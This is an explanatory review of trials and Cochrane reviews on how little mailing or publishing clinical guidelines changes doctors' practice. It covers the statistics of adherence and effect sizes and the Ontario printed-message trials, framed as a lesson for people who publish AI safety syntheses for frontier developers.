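# Why passive dissemination of clinical practice guidelines rarely changes clinician behavior, and what that suggests for AI safety guidance

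## What passive dissemination is and how changes in practice are measured

A clinical practice guideline recommends how clinicians should manage a condition, based on a review of the evidence. It might specify which patients with high blood pressure need a drug, or when back pain calls for a scan. Passive dissemination means publishing, posting or mailing guidance and leaving recipients to find, read and apply it. The method is cheap and reaches everyone on the mailing list at once. Whether clinicians then treat their patients differently has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

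### Who writes guidelines and how they travel

The current American definition of a clinical practice guideline comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). Under this definition, a guideline's recommendations must rest on a systematic review, meaning a search for all the studies on a question by methods fixed in advance, and on an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. The Institute's 1990 definition was looser and covered any systematically developed statement that helped practitioners and patients choose appropriate care. By 2011 people were using the word "guideline" for consensus statements, practice bulletins and expert advice. The 2011 report also listed what makes a guideline trustworthy, including a panel drawn from several disciplines, limits on conflicts of interest, a rating for the quality of the evidence behind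 each recommendation, and revision when important new evidence appears.

Much of the research on dissemination concerns guidelines that predate this standard. *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies* (Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 235 studies published up to 1998. In 94% of them, the reviewers could not tell what evidence the guideline was based on, and the evidence appeared to be good in only 3%. A doctor who ignored one of these guidelines may have had sound reasons, so unchanged practice does not always mean poor care.

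Many kinds of organization issue guidelines. In the United States they include medical specialty societies, disease advocacy groups, health plans, commercial companies and the federally supported Preventive Services Task Force. In Britain, the National Institute for Clinical Excellence and the Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network were set up to issue them. Around 1991, the American Medical Association's list held more than 1,200 guidelines and was growing by over 300 a year.

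Canadian developers disseminated most of their guidelines passively in the 1990s. *Twelve years of clinical practice guideline development, dissemination and evaluation in Canada* reports a survey of the developers of 1,446 guidelines released between 1994 and 1999. The developers relied largely on mailing guidelines directly to health professionals and publishing them in journals and newsletters. Only 6% evaluated their dissemination strategy, and 5% checked for an effect on patients' health.

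### Where passive dissemination ends

Reviewers use the term "printed educational materials" for guidelines, journal articles, newsletters and leaflets sent to clinicians, on paper or on screen. Giguère, Légaré and colleagues (2012), in *Printed educational materials*, call these passive dissemination strategies. Active implementation adds a lever, meaning anything attached to published guidance to change behavior, such as feedback on performance, a reminder during the consultation, a visit from a trained adviser, payment, audit or law.

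The line between passive dissemination and other interventions is blurry in practice. Grimshaw and colleagues classified their studies using a scheme from Cochrane, an international organization that produces systematic reviews of health care. Under that scheme, a guideline counts as educational material whether it is mass mailed or delivered by hand, although personal delivery surely adds something. But if a mailed guideline comes with a page of the doctor's own prescribing figures, the mailing counts as audit and feedback and is no longer passive, even though it arrives the same way and is just as easy to throw away. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, updated in 2026, defines audit and feedback as measuring clinical performance over a period and giving the results to the clinicians concerned.

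Of the 309 comparisons in the 2004 review, 147 tested printed material in combination with other strategies. Such a trial can show whether the combination worked, but not how much of the effect came from the printed material, unless another group in the trial received everything except that material.

### The assumption that clinicians lack information

Publishing a guideline and waiting for practice to change assumes that patients miss out on recommended care because their clinicians lack information, and that clinicians will act on the information once they have it. This is the information-deficit assumption. In *Retailing Research*, Jonathan Lomas (1993) traced how people who wanted research to reach practice kept this assumption while improving how the research was delivered.

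Lomas called the oldest arrangement passive diffusion. Researchers published, and a finding spread if practitioners happened to notice it, a process he likened to osmosis. For this to work, practitioners had to seek out research, judge its quality and base decisions about patients on the probabilities it reported. He cited evidence against all of this. Practitioners preferred summaries to original studies, only 30% looked at the methods of the studies they did read, and practice often departed from what the research implied.

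Dissemination replaced diffusion. In this model, a body that clinicians respect gathers the research, summarizes it in a usable form such as a guideline, and broadcasts the result, so clinicians don't have to find and appraise the studies themselves. This appeared to inform more clinicians and to make them more favorable toward the research, as Lomas and colleagues had found in 1989 with a Canadian guideline on cesarean section. But the model still assumed that information leads to changed behavior, and it treated clinical decisions as if doctors made them in isolation. By Lomas's account, few if any evaluations had shown a significant increase in research-based practice.

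Lomas called this model "active dissemination" because someone had synthesized the information and sent it out. Later reviewers call the same activity passive dissemination because the recipient still has to act on it, and their usage has prevailed.

His own proposal was coordinated implementation. Practitioners hear from patients, colleagues, hospital administrators, insurers and drug companies as well as from guideline panels, so a guideline has to reach them through several of these channels to compete. A hospital can build the recommendation into its reminder system or peer review, and an insurer can build it into the fee schedule. He conceded to skeptical clinicians that some doctors understand a guideline but decline to follow it because they judge that it will not help their patients. He set that possibility aside by assuming the synthesis was valid, but anyone reading the trials has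 to keep it in mind.

### Adherence, and why doctors' own reports are weak evidence of it

Adherence means doing what the guideline recommends for the patients it covers, as shown by records. In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999) calculated it by dividing the percentage of patients who received a service by the percentage who should have received it under the guideline. If 60% of a practice's patients qualify for a test, and 30% of all its patients qualify and get it, adherence is 50%. The calculation requires a guideline precise enough to identify who qualifies, and many are not.

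It is much easier to ask doctors what they do than to check. By 1995, 41% of studies of guideline adherence relied on self-report alone. Adams and colleagues looked for studies that had measured the same practices both ways, comparing questionnaires or interviews with medical records, billing data, prescriptions or notes from trained actors posing as patients. They found ten usable studies with 37 comparisons. Self-reported adherence was higher than the objective measure in 87% of the comparisons, and the median overestimate was 27 percentage points.

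An error of that size would obscure the effects that guideline trials look for, most of which are well under ten points. It would cancel out in comparisons between groups if it were the same in each, but there is reason to doubt that it is. Adams and colleagues suggest that sending out a guideline puts clinicians under social pressure to give the approved answer, and two of the few comparisons without overstatement involved general practitioners who seemed not to know the guideline at all. If Adams and colleagues are right, a mailing could raise reported adherence simply by teaching doctors what to report.

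Records can also be incomplete. A doctor may examine a patient and not write it down, which makes the gap between what doctors report and what they do look wider than it is. Ten studies is also a small sample, but the overstatement appeared in both preventive care and drug treatment, and in both rich and poor countries. Grimshaw and colleagues excluded studies that used only clinicians' general accounts of their own practice, and the Cochrane reviews of audit and feedback and of printed materials accept only objective measures of practice.

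### Expressing the size of a change

The simplest measure is the percentage-point difference, which is the share of patients given recommended care in the intervention group minus the share in the control group. If 54% of patients get the right drug in practices that received a guideline and 50% get it in practices that didn't, the difference is 4 points. The same result is an 8% relative improvement, which sounds larger. Grimshaw and colleagues called a difference of up to 5 points small, up to 10 modest, up to 20 moderate, and above 20 large.

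Many reviews report an odds ratio instead. The odds of recommended care are the share of patients who get it divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds in the intervention group divided by the odds in the control group. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, a Cochrane review of February 2026, gives a ratio of 1.34 for strategies designed around local obstacles, compared with no strategy. To turn that into points one needs a baseline. At 50%, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Multiplying by 1.34 gives odds of 1.34, and the corresponding share is 1.34 divided by 2.34, or about 57%. In general, for a baseline share p and an odds ratio R:

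new share = R × p / (1 − p + R × p)

The 7-point gain applies only to that baseline. The same odds ratio raises adherence from 10% to 13%, or from 90% to just over 92%. Readers can easily misread an odds ratio of 1.34 as "34% more patients", which is wrong at all three baselines.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group received. SUPPORT Summaries (2016), a series of digests of systematic reviews, converted a ratio of 1.56 from an earlier edition of the tailoring review into a rise from 60% to 70%. That ratio pooled 15 trials with different kinds of control. Eight compared a tailored strategy with an untailored one, and in seven of those the untailored strategy was written material or guidelines, so the control group received passive dissemination.

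Older reviews often summarized trials by counting how many had "worked", which ignores the size of the effect and treats a small, inconclusive trial as a failure. Grimshaw and colleagues used medians. If a trial reported five outcomes and named none as primary, they ranked the five effects and took the middle one, then took the median across trials. A median is usually reported with an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results. For example, Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*, which includes studies up to 2019, reports a median improvement of 4 points and an interquartile range of 1 to 9.

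A few spectacular results have little effect on a median, but a median gives tiny trials the same weight as huge ones. For audit and feedback, Cochrane found from 177 studies a median improvement of 2.7 points (interquartile range 0 to 8.6), a weighted mean improvement of 6.2 points and an odds ratio of 1.47. The median for printed materials was 4 points, so feedback looks worse by its median and better by its mean. Only the medians are the same kind of statistic, and even they come from different trials with different starting levels.

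### Trials by practice and studies over time

The strongest design for these questions is the cluster randomized trial, which assigns whole practices or hospitals to each group rather than individual patients. If researchers assigned patients individually, one doctor would often treat patients in both groups, and reading the guideline would influence how that doctor treated the control patients too. The trial would then understate the guideline's effect.

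Clustering also reduces the information in a sample, because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per practice and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between practices. With 50 patients from each of 20 practices and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so the 1,000 patients carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

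Researchers who skip this step usually get the size of the effect about right but claim far too much certainty for it. Grimshaw and colleagues found this mistake in the main analyses of 53% of the cluster randomized trials they reviewed, so they could report many effect sizes from the older literature but could not say which were statistically significant.

When a national body publishes a guideline for everyone on the same day, there is no control group. Researchers then use an interrupted time series. They fit a line to the trend in practice over the months before publication, extend it forward, and measure how far actual practice departs from it. A sudden jump is a change in level, and a steeper or flatter line afterwards is a change in slope. Researchers need to report both, because a jump followed by a downward slope suggests an effect that wears off, which the jump alone would not show.

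The main risk is mistaking an existing trend for an effect of the guideline. Suppose that use of a drug has been rising by one percentage point a month for a year when a guideline endorsing it appears, and that use keeps rising at the same rate. Average use in the year after publication will be 12 points higher than in the year before, even though the guideline had no effect. Such trends are common because the trials that a guideline summarizes have often been in print for years. Time series make up 50 of the 84 studies in Cochrane's review of printed materials, and most of them were retrospective and neither stated an expected effect in advance nor acknowledged an existing trend. The review rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, and its 4-point figure comes from the randomized trials alone.

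People who work on AI safety now face a problem similar to that of guideline writers. They publish AI safety syntheses, documents that gather research on AI risks and safeguards and explain to developers what it supports. Their most important readers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Very few studies have tested whether these companies act on what they read, so the much larger medical literature is worth consulting, allowing for the differences between a family doctor and a corporation.

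## How much practice changes when a guideline is only published or mailed

Since 1997, six teams of reviewers have estimated how much printed guidance changes clinical practice. Their estimates range from no detectable effect to a gain of 8 percentage points, and the most recent is 4 points. The estimates differ mostly because the teams included different trials and combined them in different ways. There is little sign that doctors' response to printed guidance has changed over that time.

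### Early studies that found almost nothing

The US National Institutes of Health convened panels of experts at consensus conferences and published their recommendations. RAND evaluated the program, and *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) reported the main findings. For one part of the evaluation, researchers used the medical records of 2,770 patients in ten Washington State hospitals to check care against 12 recommendations from four panels, on breast cancer surgery, steroid receptor tests in breast cancer, cesarean birth and coronary bypass surgery. The records covered the 24 months before each conference and 13 to 24 months after it. The program was moderately successful in reaching the intended doctors, but their practice mostly stayed the same.

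A before-and-after comparison like this one counts any improvement already under way as an effect of the guideline, so the failure to find change is harder to dismiss. But the comparison covered only four topics in one state, so the result may not generalize.

Freemantle, Harvey and colleagues (1997) then published an early Cochrane review of printed educational materials, which Cochrane has since withdrawn and later reviews have followed up. They found 11 studies with more than 1,848 physicians, and nine of the studies compared printed material with nothing. The estimated benefits to practice ranged from −3% to 243%, and the reviewers did not try to combine them because the reporting was so poor. They called the effects small and of uncertain clinical significance. According to Grimshaw and colleagues, the 1997 team set aside comparisons with faulty statistics and found that none of the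 rest were statistically significant.

### Why counting significant results misleads

A result is statistically significant if a difference that large would rarely occur by chance when the material had no effect. Reaching that threshold depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect, and guideline trials have usually been small.

Suppose mailing a guideline raises recommended care from 50% to 54%, and a trial tests it with 20 practices and 1,000 patients in each group, as in the earlier clustering example. Because of clustering, each group provides only as much information as about 290 independent patients. The measured difference has a standard error of about 4 points and must exceed roughly 8 points to be significant, so the trial has about a 16% chance of detecting the effect. If five teams each ran such a trial, there would be a 40% chance that none got a significant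 result. A reviewer who counted significant results would then report that the guideline failed in all five trials, even though it improved care.

The trial would need about 170 practices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference. The studies in the 2004 review that allocated whole clusters, such as practices or hospitals, had a median of seven clusters per group.

Counting significant results can also make guidelines look more effective than they are. Some results are significant only because the researchers ignored clustering, and a trial that measures twenty outcomes has twenty chances of a false positive. The count also doesn't measure the size of the effect, which someone deciding whether to mail a guideline needs to know.

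### From 8 points to 2

Grimshaw and colleagues tried to estimate how much educational materials alone change practice. Of their 309 comparisons, 18 tested such materials against no intervention, and only five of those gave usable data on the share of patients who received the recommended care. Four of the five were cluster randomized trials, and all four favored the materials, with effects between 3.6 and 17 percentage points and a median of 8.1.

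That median is based on little evidence. One of the four effects was 6 points, and the remaining one must have been about 10 for the median to be 8.1, so the figure is the midpoint between two trials. The fifth study, which randomized patients rather than practices, found care 8.3 points worse in the group whose doctors had the material. Including it lowers the median to 6. The reviewers had a reason to keep the designs apart, since randomizing patients tends to understate an effect. But that would only shrink a benefit toward zero, so it can't explain why care was worse.

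Two of the four cluster trials had errors in their analysis, the significance of a third could not be determined, and the fourth found no significant effect. Grimshaw and colleagues noted that the 1997 method would have led them to much the same conclusion as the 1997 team. They did not call printed materials effective, but said that such materials may improve care, perhaps briefly, and that policy makers should not dismiss them. They also warned against ranking interventions by their medians, because researchers choose the intervention they expect to work in their own setting. Such a ranking would put a mailed leaflet above audit and feedback, whose median was 7 points.

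Later papers repeated the number more often than its caveats. Ten years later, *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care*, the report of a Canadian diabetes trial, still cited an 8% improvement for educational materials, alongside a newer estimate of 2%.

A 2008 Cochrane review by Farmer and colleagues came in between and covered studies up to March 2007. SUPPORT's *Do printed educational materials have any effect on professional practice and health* (2009) reports that the review included 23 studies, 12 of them randomized. Six trials reported the share of patients given recommended care, and their median effect was 4.3 percentage points, with a range of −8.0 to 9.6. No effect came near 17 points, so the trial that had topped the 2004 list was either left out or had a smaller effect after the reviewers adjusted its result. The set also now included a trial in which care got worse.

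For the 2012 edition, Giguère and colleagues rewrote the search from scratch to focus on printed rather than published material, and reran it from the earliest records to June 2011. They found 45 studies, 14 of them randomized. Seven trials with 54 outcomes gave a median of 2 points and a range of 0 to 11. The median fell by half even though these trials no longer included the one with the 8-point deterioration. The median of seven trials is the fourth-largest effect, so replacing one or two trials near the middle can halve or double it.

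| Review | Studies up to | Randomized trials behind the figure | Median gain in recommended care | Spread between trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimshaw and colleagues (2004) | 1998 | 4 | 8.1 points | 3.6 to 17 (full range) |
| Farmer and colleagues (2008) | March 2007 | 6 | 4.3 points | −8.0 to 9.6 (full range) |
| Giguère and colleagues (2012) | June 2011 | 7 | 2 points | 0 to 11 (full range) |
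| Cochrane (2020) | February 2019 | a subset of 32 | 4 points | 1 to 9 (middle half) |

### The 2020 update

The current edition of the Cochrane review includes 84 studies, 82 of which compared the material with no intervention. Of the 84, 32 were randomized trials, more than twice as many as in the 2012 edition. The 4-point median comes from trials that randomized 3,963 health professionals. The reviewers rate its certainty as moderate, meaning that further research could well change it. Half of the randomized trials were at risk of selection bias, so their groups may have differed from the start.

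Some trials measured practice as a quantity, such as the number of prescriptions a doctor wrote. In these trials, the median improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation. The middle half of results included some where practice worsened and some where it improved, and the evidence was of very low certainty.

The median effect on patients' health was a gain of 2 points, with the middle half of results between −0.5 and 9. Cochrane's summary describes this inconsistently. Its key message is that printed materials probably make little or no difference to health, but its conclusion is that they may slightly improve it. The first wording is safer, as the arithmetic below shows.

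The reviewers also sorted the materials by source, delivery channel, content and format, but could not tell from the data whether some kinds worked better. Design may still matter, but a few dozen trials on different topics cannot separate the effect of a short text from that of a respected sender. Researchers had directly tested only one characteristic, the medium. In a randomized trial with 139 professionals, a computerized version did about 2 points worse than the same material on paper, with low certainty, so there is no clear evidence that moving guidelines from paper to screen would help.

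The 2020 edition is still the one on Cochrane's website. Its search ended in February 2019, so the estimate leaves out more than seven years of later trials.

### Reading a median of medians

All three Cochrane figures are medians of the individual trials' medians, so each trial counts equally, regardless of its size.

If one trial has 300 patients and finds a gain of 9 points, a second has 2,000 and finds 4, and a third has 200,000 and finds no gain, the median gain is 4 points, but the average gain per patient is about a twentieth of a point. The median describes a typical trial, while the average describes a typical patient in the trials. Most readers assume they are looking at a pooled effect, which is closer to the average. A pooled effect weights each trial by its precision and comes with a confidence interval, a range of true effects compatible with the data.

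The interquartile range of 1 to 9 points shows where the middle half of the trial results fell, and some of that spread is chance. If every mailing had a true effect of 4 points, and every trial were the size of the one with 20 practices per group, the middle half of the results would still run from about 1 to 7. So the range is poor evidence that mailing a good guideline would have an effect of 9 points and mailing a bad one an effect of only 1. Nor can it be used to forecast the effect of the next mailing, which will depend on how many patients already receive the care, what the obstacles are, and whether doctors have heard the message before.

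### A pooled result close to zero

In *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials*, Grudniewicz, Kealy and colleagues (2015) reviewed 40 studies of primary care doctors, 37 of them randomized. They pooled results from 26 of the studies in eight analyses, none of which showed a significant effect.

The largest analysis of doctors' behavior combined nine studies and 3.27 million patients. It found a relative risk of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.01), meaning that the share of patients who got the recommended care was 0.99 times as large with the material as without it. If half of the patients would have received the care anyway, the interval corresponds to between 48.5% and 50.5% receiving it with the material, well below the 54% that a 4-point gain would produce.

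For patients' health, the relative risk was 1.00 across 935,252 patients. A single trial, the Canadian diabetes toolkit study, carried all of the statistical weight. Without it, the relative risk among the remaining 1,463 patients was 1.09, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.29. Cochrane reports 935,015 patients in its own analysis of patients' health, so it probably included the same trial. But that analysis counted every trial equally, and the median was 2 points.

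Grudniewicz and colleagues concluded that printed materials do not improve the knowledge or behavior of primary care doctors. The nine-study analysis supports their conclusion about behavior, but their evidence does not support the one about knowledge. Three studies of knowledge gave a relative risk of 1.51 with an interval from 0.90 to 2.52, which is compatible with a slight loss or a very large gain. Treating that result as proof of no effect repeats the mistake of counting significant results. Five of their eight analyses had three studies or fewer, and they acknowledge that these may have been too small to detect the expected differences. Among 71 outcomes they could not pool, 14 improved significantly, but ten of those came from two studies, one on referrals for chest X-rays and the other on antipsychotic prescribing.

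Grudniewicz and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between their result and Cochrane's 2012 figure. The two reviews shared only 11 studies. Printed material may work on specialists but not on primary care doctors, or Cochrane may have inflated the effect by using several outcomes from each trial. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* (2015), an overview of systematic reviews, gives some support to the first explanation. It covers six reviews that dealt only with educational materials. Four found some benefit to practice, and the two that found none were both about primary care. But many studies in the 2012 review did not make the doctors' specialty clear, and nobody had compared the groups directly. The second explanation is hard to assess because there is no obvious reason why the median of several outcomes would show a larger effect than one outcome picked at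 random, which is what Grudniewicz and colleagues used.

Weighting seems a simpler explanation. Some very large trials, including mailing trials in Ontario, found no measurable effect, and a pooled analysis gives them most of the weight. There is a case for this weighting, because a small trial that finds nothing is more likely to stay unpublished than a large one. But a few large trials cover only a few topics, and a null result for a diabetes toolkit may be weak evidence about a guideline on X-rays.

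All these figures measure the effect of sending the material. Most of the researchers did not know whether doctors had received and read it, so the effect of reading a guideline could be larger.

### What 4 points means for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients in a district qualify for a drug and 500 of them already take it. If mailing out a guideline has the median effect, an increase of 4 percentage points, 540 patients will then take the drug. The number going without it will fall by 8%, from 500 to 460.

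The number of patients taking the drug would be 510 at the lower quartile of the 2020 review and 590 at the upper quartile. It would be 520 using the 2012 median and 581 using the 2004 median. The pooled result from primary care gives 495, with an interval from 485 to 505. Under all of these estimates, most of the patients who were not getting the drug before would still not be getting it.

Patients' health changes less than clinicians' practice does. If the drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it for five years, treating the 40 additional patients for that long will prevent about 0.8 heart attacks. Closing the whole gap would prevent ten. Few trials could detect a difference of less than one event per 1,000 patients, so we should expect no measurable health benefit even when the mailing changes practice.

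The same arithmetic casts doubt on the 2-point median for patients' health. It would mean that 20 of the 40 newly treated patients got healthier because of the treatment, and few treatments help half the people who receive them. The two medians come from different trials, so comparing them this way is only a rough check, but the 2 points are more likely to reflect chance variation among small trials than real gains in health.

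### The case for mailing anyway

Grimshaw and colleagues argued in 2004 that a cheap, feasible intervention with a small effect can be more efficient than an expensive one with a larger effect. They interviewed seven clinicians in the British health service about what it would take to run six kinds of program. Six of the seven ranked distributing printed material as the least demanding. The clinicians generally thought that only printed material and short lunchtime meetings were feasible with the resources they had.

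Even a small gain can justify the cost of mailing a guideline, as a hypothetical example shows. If mailing it to 1,000 doctors costs $2 per doctor, and each doctor has 50 eligible patients, a gain of 4 percentage points would bring recommended care to 2,000 more patients at $1 per patient. A gain of half a point would reach 250 more patients at $8 per patient, which is still inexpensive for most treatments worth recommending.

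A second intervention might cost $200 per doctor and achieve an 8-point improvement. It would reach 4,000 patients at $50 each, fifty times the mailing's cost per patient. The mailing would miss 2,000 of those patients, and reaching them would cost an extra $99 each. If proper treatment is worth $500 to a patient, the health service should pay for the second intervention too, despite its higher cost per patient.

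The argument for mailing guidelines also depends on the effect being real. A mailing is excellent value if it improves practice by 4 points and good value at half a point, but the pooled primary care result is also compatible with no effect, in which case the money is wasted. A low price also doesn't help if the recommended care isn't worth having. Grimshaw and colleagues cite work by Mason and colleagues, who combined the cost of changing practice with the costs and benefits of the treatment itself. In British primary care, visits to doctors were worth the money when they promoted ACE inhibitors for heart failure, but not when they promoted a switch from newer antidepressants to older ones. The same reasoning applies to mailings, and a successful one also adds the cost of extra drugs and tests.

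The cost of mailing a guideline includes doctors' time as well as postage. If each of the 1,000 doctors spends 15 minutes on the guideline, that takes 250 hours, which at $100 an hour costs more than twelve times as much as the mailing. Doctors' time is also limited, so each additional mailing leaves less of it for the others. One general practitioner in the interviews thought that a practice could manage two guidelines a year at most, counting the training and reminders that went with them. If a body develops a guideline in order to mail it, the total should also include the cost of development. If the guideline already exists, only the cost of distribution counts.

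Few studies have measured what it costs to disseminate a guideline. Freemantle and colleagues found no full economic analysis among their studies, and SUPPORT found no information on the cost of the materials in the 2008 set. In the 2004 review, 25 of 235 studies had any data on the cost of developing, disseminating or implementing a guideline, and only four had data robust enough to use. So the belief that mailing pays for itself is plausible but largely untested. Senders could test it cheaply by mailing to half of their list first and comparing records. However, *Twelve years of clinical practice guideline development, dissemination and evaluation in Canada*, a survey of guideline developers, found that few check the effects of their guidelines at all.

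### "Rarely changes" or "changes little on average"

Papers often claim that simply disseminating a guideline produces no significant change in practice. *A cluster randomized controlled trial comparing three methods of disseminating practice guidelines* (2006), which reports a trial on croup guidelines, calls this view widely accepted. *‘It depends’* (2024), an overview of 86 systematic reviews, reports the negative conclusion of Grudniewicz and colleagues about printed materials.

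Summaries of the same number can differ a good deal. Farmer and colleagues thought their 4.3-point median might be a benefit to practice. SUPPORT described it as "little or no difference", and Health Evidence, which summarizes reviews for public health workers, described it as "no improvement". When Cochrane arrived at 4 points in 2020, it said printed materials "probably improve" practice, so anyone who read only the verdicts would think the evidence had reversed.

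The claim that mailing a guideline "rarely changes" practice fits the trials only if it refers to large changes. In the 2020 review, three quarters of the trials behind the 4-point figure found a gain of at least 1 point, and no more than a quarter found a gain above 9 points. If printed material never had any effect, about half of the trials should have fallen below zero. Unpublished failures may account for some of the surplus of gains, but probably not all of it.

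It is therefore more accurate to say that publishing or mailing a guideline changes practice little on average. The average change is probably between zero and 4 points, and nearer to zero if the largest trials deserve the most weight. The evidence is better for doctors' behavior than for patients' health.

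## Large mailing trials in Ontario and what happened inside them

Several of the large trials that pull the pooled estimates toward zero took place in Ontario, Canada. Three of them, the Ontario Printed Educational Message trials, are the strongest direct test of whether mailed guidance changes practice. Each involved about 5,000 family doctors, and the researchers used the province's health insurance records to see what care patients received. None of the three mailings had a detectable effect. Surveys of some of the doctors before and after two of the mailings give some idea of why.

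### One newsletter, two formats

The researchers sent the messages with *informed*, a free newsletter of research summaries that the Institute for Clinical Evaluative Sciences in Toronto mailed to nearly 15,000 health care providers until 2007. They prepared each message in two formats. The "insert" was a two-page article in the newsletter's usual style, with background, a summary of the guideline and references. The "outsert" was a postcard-sized card on the front page with brief instructions for doctors. Some practices received the article, some the card and some both. A control group received the same issue with neither, so the researchers could separate the effect of the message from that of the rest of the mailing.

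The researchers randomized whole practices and counted doctors with the same street address as one practice, so colleagues in the same office got the same material. The trials' public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Ontario Printed Educational Message trial (OPEM)* (2005), describes three separate trials, each with its own randomization. The January 2005 issue of the newsletter urged more intensive drug treatment for older patients with diabetes, the April issue promoted eye screening in diabetes, and the July issue promoted thiazides, a cheap class of drug, as the first treatment for high blood pressure.

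The registry entry dates from 21 July 2005, after the mailings had begun. Late registration usually raises the suspicion that researchers chose their outcomes after seeing the data. That concern matters less here because researchers who do this are normally looking for an effect, and these trials reported none.

In other respects, the circumstances favored the mailings. The researchers chose common medical conditions for which many patients were not getting recommended care and cost was not an obstacle. Ontario's public insurance paid for the eye examinations and covered prescription drugs for people aged 65 and over. The doctors did not have to volunteer, so the results apply to ordinary practices, not only to those of enthusiasts.

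### Results of the three trials

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment prevents most of the loss. Canadian guidelines called for an eye examination at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and every two years afterwards. The April mailing told doctors that screening helps prevent vision loss and that provincial insurance covers it for patients with diabetes. Some doctors also got a pad of reminder slips to hand to patients. *Printed educational messages aimed at family practitioners fail to increase retinal screening* (Zwarenstein, Shiller and colleagues, 2014) reports results for 179,833 patients of 5,048 doctors. In the control group, 31.6% of patients had an eye examination within 90 days of seeing their doctor, compared with between 31.2% and 32.8% in the groups whose doctors received a message. The highest figure was for patients whose doctors received the card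 alone, but the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for clustering.

The 31.6% covers only patients with diabetes who had not had an eye examination in the previous nine months, so it is not Ontario's screening rate. The researchers excluded the other two thirds of the patients with diabetes who visited these doctors. Some of the remaining patients had probably been examined a little earlier and were not yet due for another examination under the two-year guideline. The comparison between groups is still fair, but doctors had less room to improve than the low percentage suggests.

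*Printed educational messages fail to increase use of thiazides as first-line medication* (Zwarenstein, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2016) examined the first prescriptions of 23,508 patients aged 66 or over who were starting treatment for uncomplicated high blood pressure. Their 4,504 doctors prescribed a thiazide alone to 27.6% of patients in the control group, 27.4% in the group whose doctors were sent the article, 26.8% in the group whose doctors were sent the card and 28.3% in the group whose doctors were sent both.

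This trial also tested whether a better-written card would do more. A team that included three health psychologists wrote a second version aimed at the attitudes and social pressures that, according to one psychological theory, determine what people intend to do. The plain card listed three clinical advantages of thiazides in 40 words. The psychologists' card used 85 words and included the statements that doctors could "feel good about giving your patients the most effective treatment" and that the Canadian Hypertension Education Program recommended it. It also included a question about whether they would routinely prescribe thiazides, with the "yes" emphasized. The rate was 27.3% with the plain card alone and 26.3% with the psychologists' card alone. When the cards were combined with the article, the rates were 27.8% and 28.9%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

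The January mailing went out first but was reported last. *Printed educational materials directed at Ontario family physicians do not improve adherence* (Howie, Klar and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 185,454 patients over 65 with diabetes. The message recommended more than one blood pressure drug, including an ACE inhibitor, and a drug to lower cholesterol. The researchers counted patients whose doctors added one of these drugs or raised a dose over the following year. Doctors did this for 46.4% of patients in the control group, 45.5% when the doctors were sent the article, 46.0% when they were sent the card and 46.2% when they were sent both.

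This outcome is a looser measure of adherence than the other two. Before the mailing, about 60% of the patients were taking an ACE inhibitor and 64% a cholesterol-lowering drug. Some needed no further treatment, and doctors often adjust doses for reasons unrelated to a guideline. If the mailing had prompted a few new prescriptions, they would have been harder to detect among these changes.

| | Diabetes prescribing | Eye screening | Thiazides |
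|---|---|---|---|
| Mailed | January 2005 | April 2005 | July 2005 |
| Doctors analyzed | 4,957 | 5,048 | 4,504 |
| Patients analyzed | 185,454 | 179,833 | 23,508 |
| Outcome in the control group | 46.4% | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Outcome in groups sent a message | 45.5% to 46.2% | 31.2% to 32.8% | 26.8% to 28.3% |
| Largest gain compatible with the data | about 1 point | 1.1 points | 3.5 points |

### Why the results exclude a 5-point gain

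The researchers ran the trials mainly because the 2004 review had found a median gain of 8.1 points. They designed the trials to detect a gain of 5 points, which they thought would still be well worth the price of a letter. For eye screening, they estimated that a gain of that size would prevent blindness in more than 100 people in Ontario each year.

A power calculation estimates how likely a trial is to detect an effect of a given size. For the eye screening trial, the researchers assumed 1,250 practices per group, three eligible patients per doctor, a starting rate of 36% and an intracluster correlation of 0.1. With one doctor per practice, each group would have 3,750 patients, statistically equivalent to about 3,100 independent patients. The standard error of the difference between two groups would then be about 1.2 percentage points. A true gain of 5 points is about four times that,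 so the trial would rarely miss it. The researchers' simulations put the power above 97%.

After a trial, the confidence interval is a better guide than the power calculation to which effects the results exclude. For doctors who received the article, the card and the reminder slips, Zwarenstein and colleagues calculated that the true effect on eye screening lay between a loss of 1.3 points and a gain of 1.1. This range is narrower than they had planned for, because the average practice had about 43 eligible patients and the intracluster correlation was only 0.024. It excludes both the 5-point gain they had hoped for and the 4-point median effect in Cochrane's current review.

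The thiazide trial was less precise. It had about six patients per practice, and the intracluster correlation was 0.18, twice what the researchers had assumed. Their widest interval, for the article combined with the psychologists' card, ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.5. Converting their odds ratios with the formula given earlier gives a slightly wider interval, from −1.8 to 4.0, which still excludes 5 points. The upper limits for the article alone and the cards alone were below 2 points.

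Zwarenstein and colleagues concluded that printed messages should not be used routinely to improve eye screening, despite their low cost. A very small gain remains possible, because their confidence interval includes an increase of 1 percentage point, or about 1,800 more examinations among the patients in the trial. But the trial gives no reason to expect such a gain, and the interval also includes a loss of 1 point.

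### What the surveys found about doctors' intentions

Insurance records show what patients received but not what doctors thought, so researchers ran process evaluations for two of the trials to study how the intervention worked or why it failed. Both evaluations used the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people act when they intend to and believe they can. In this theory, intention depends on attitude (whether people think the action is a good idea), the social norm (whether they think people who matter to them expect it) and perceived control (whether they think it is within their power).

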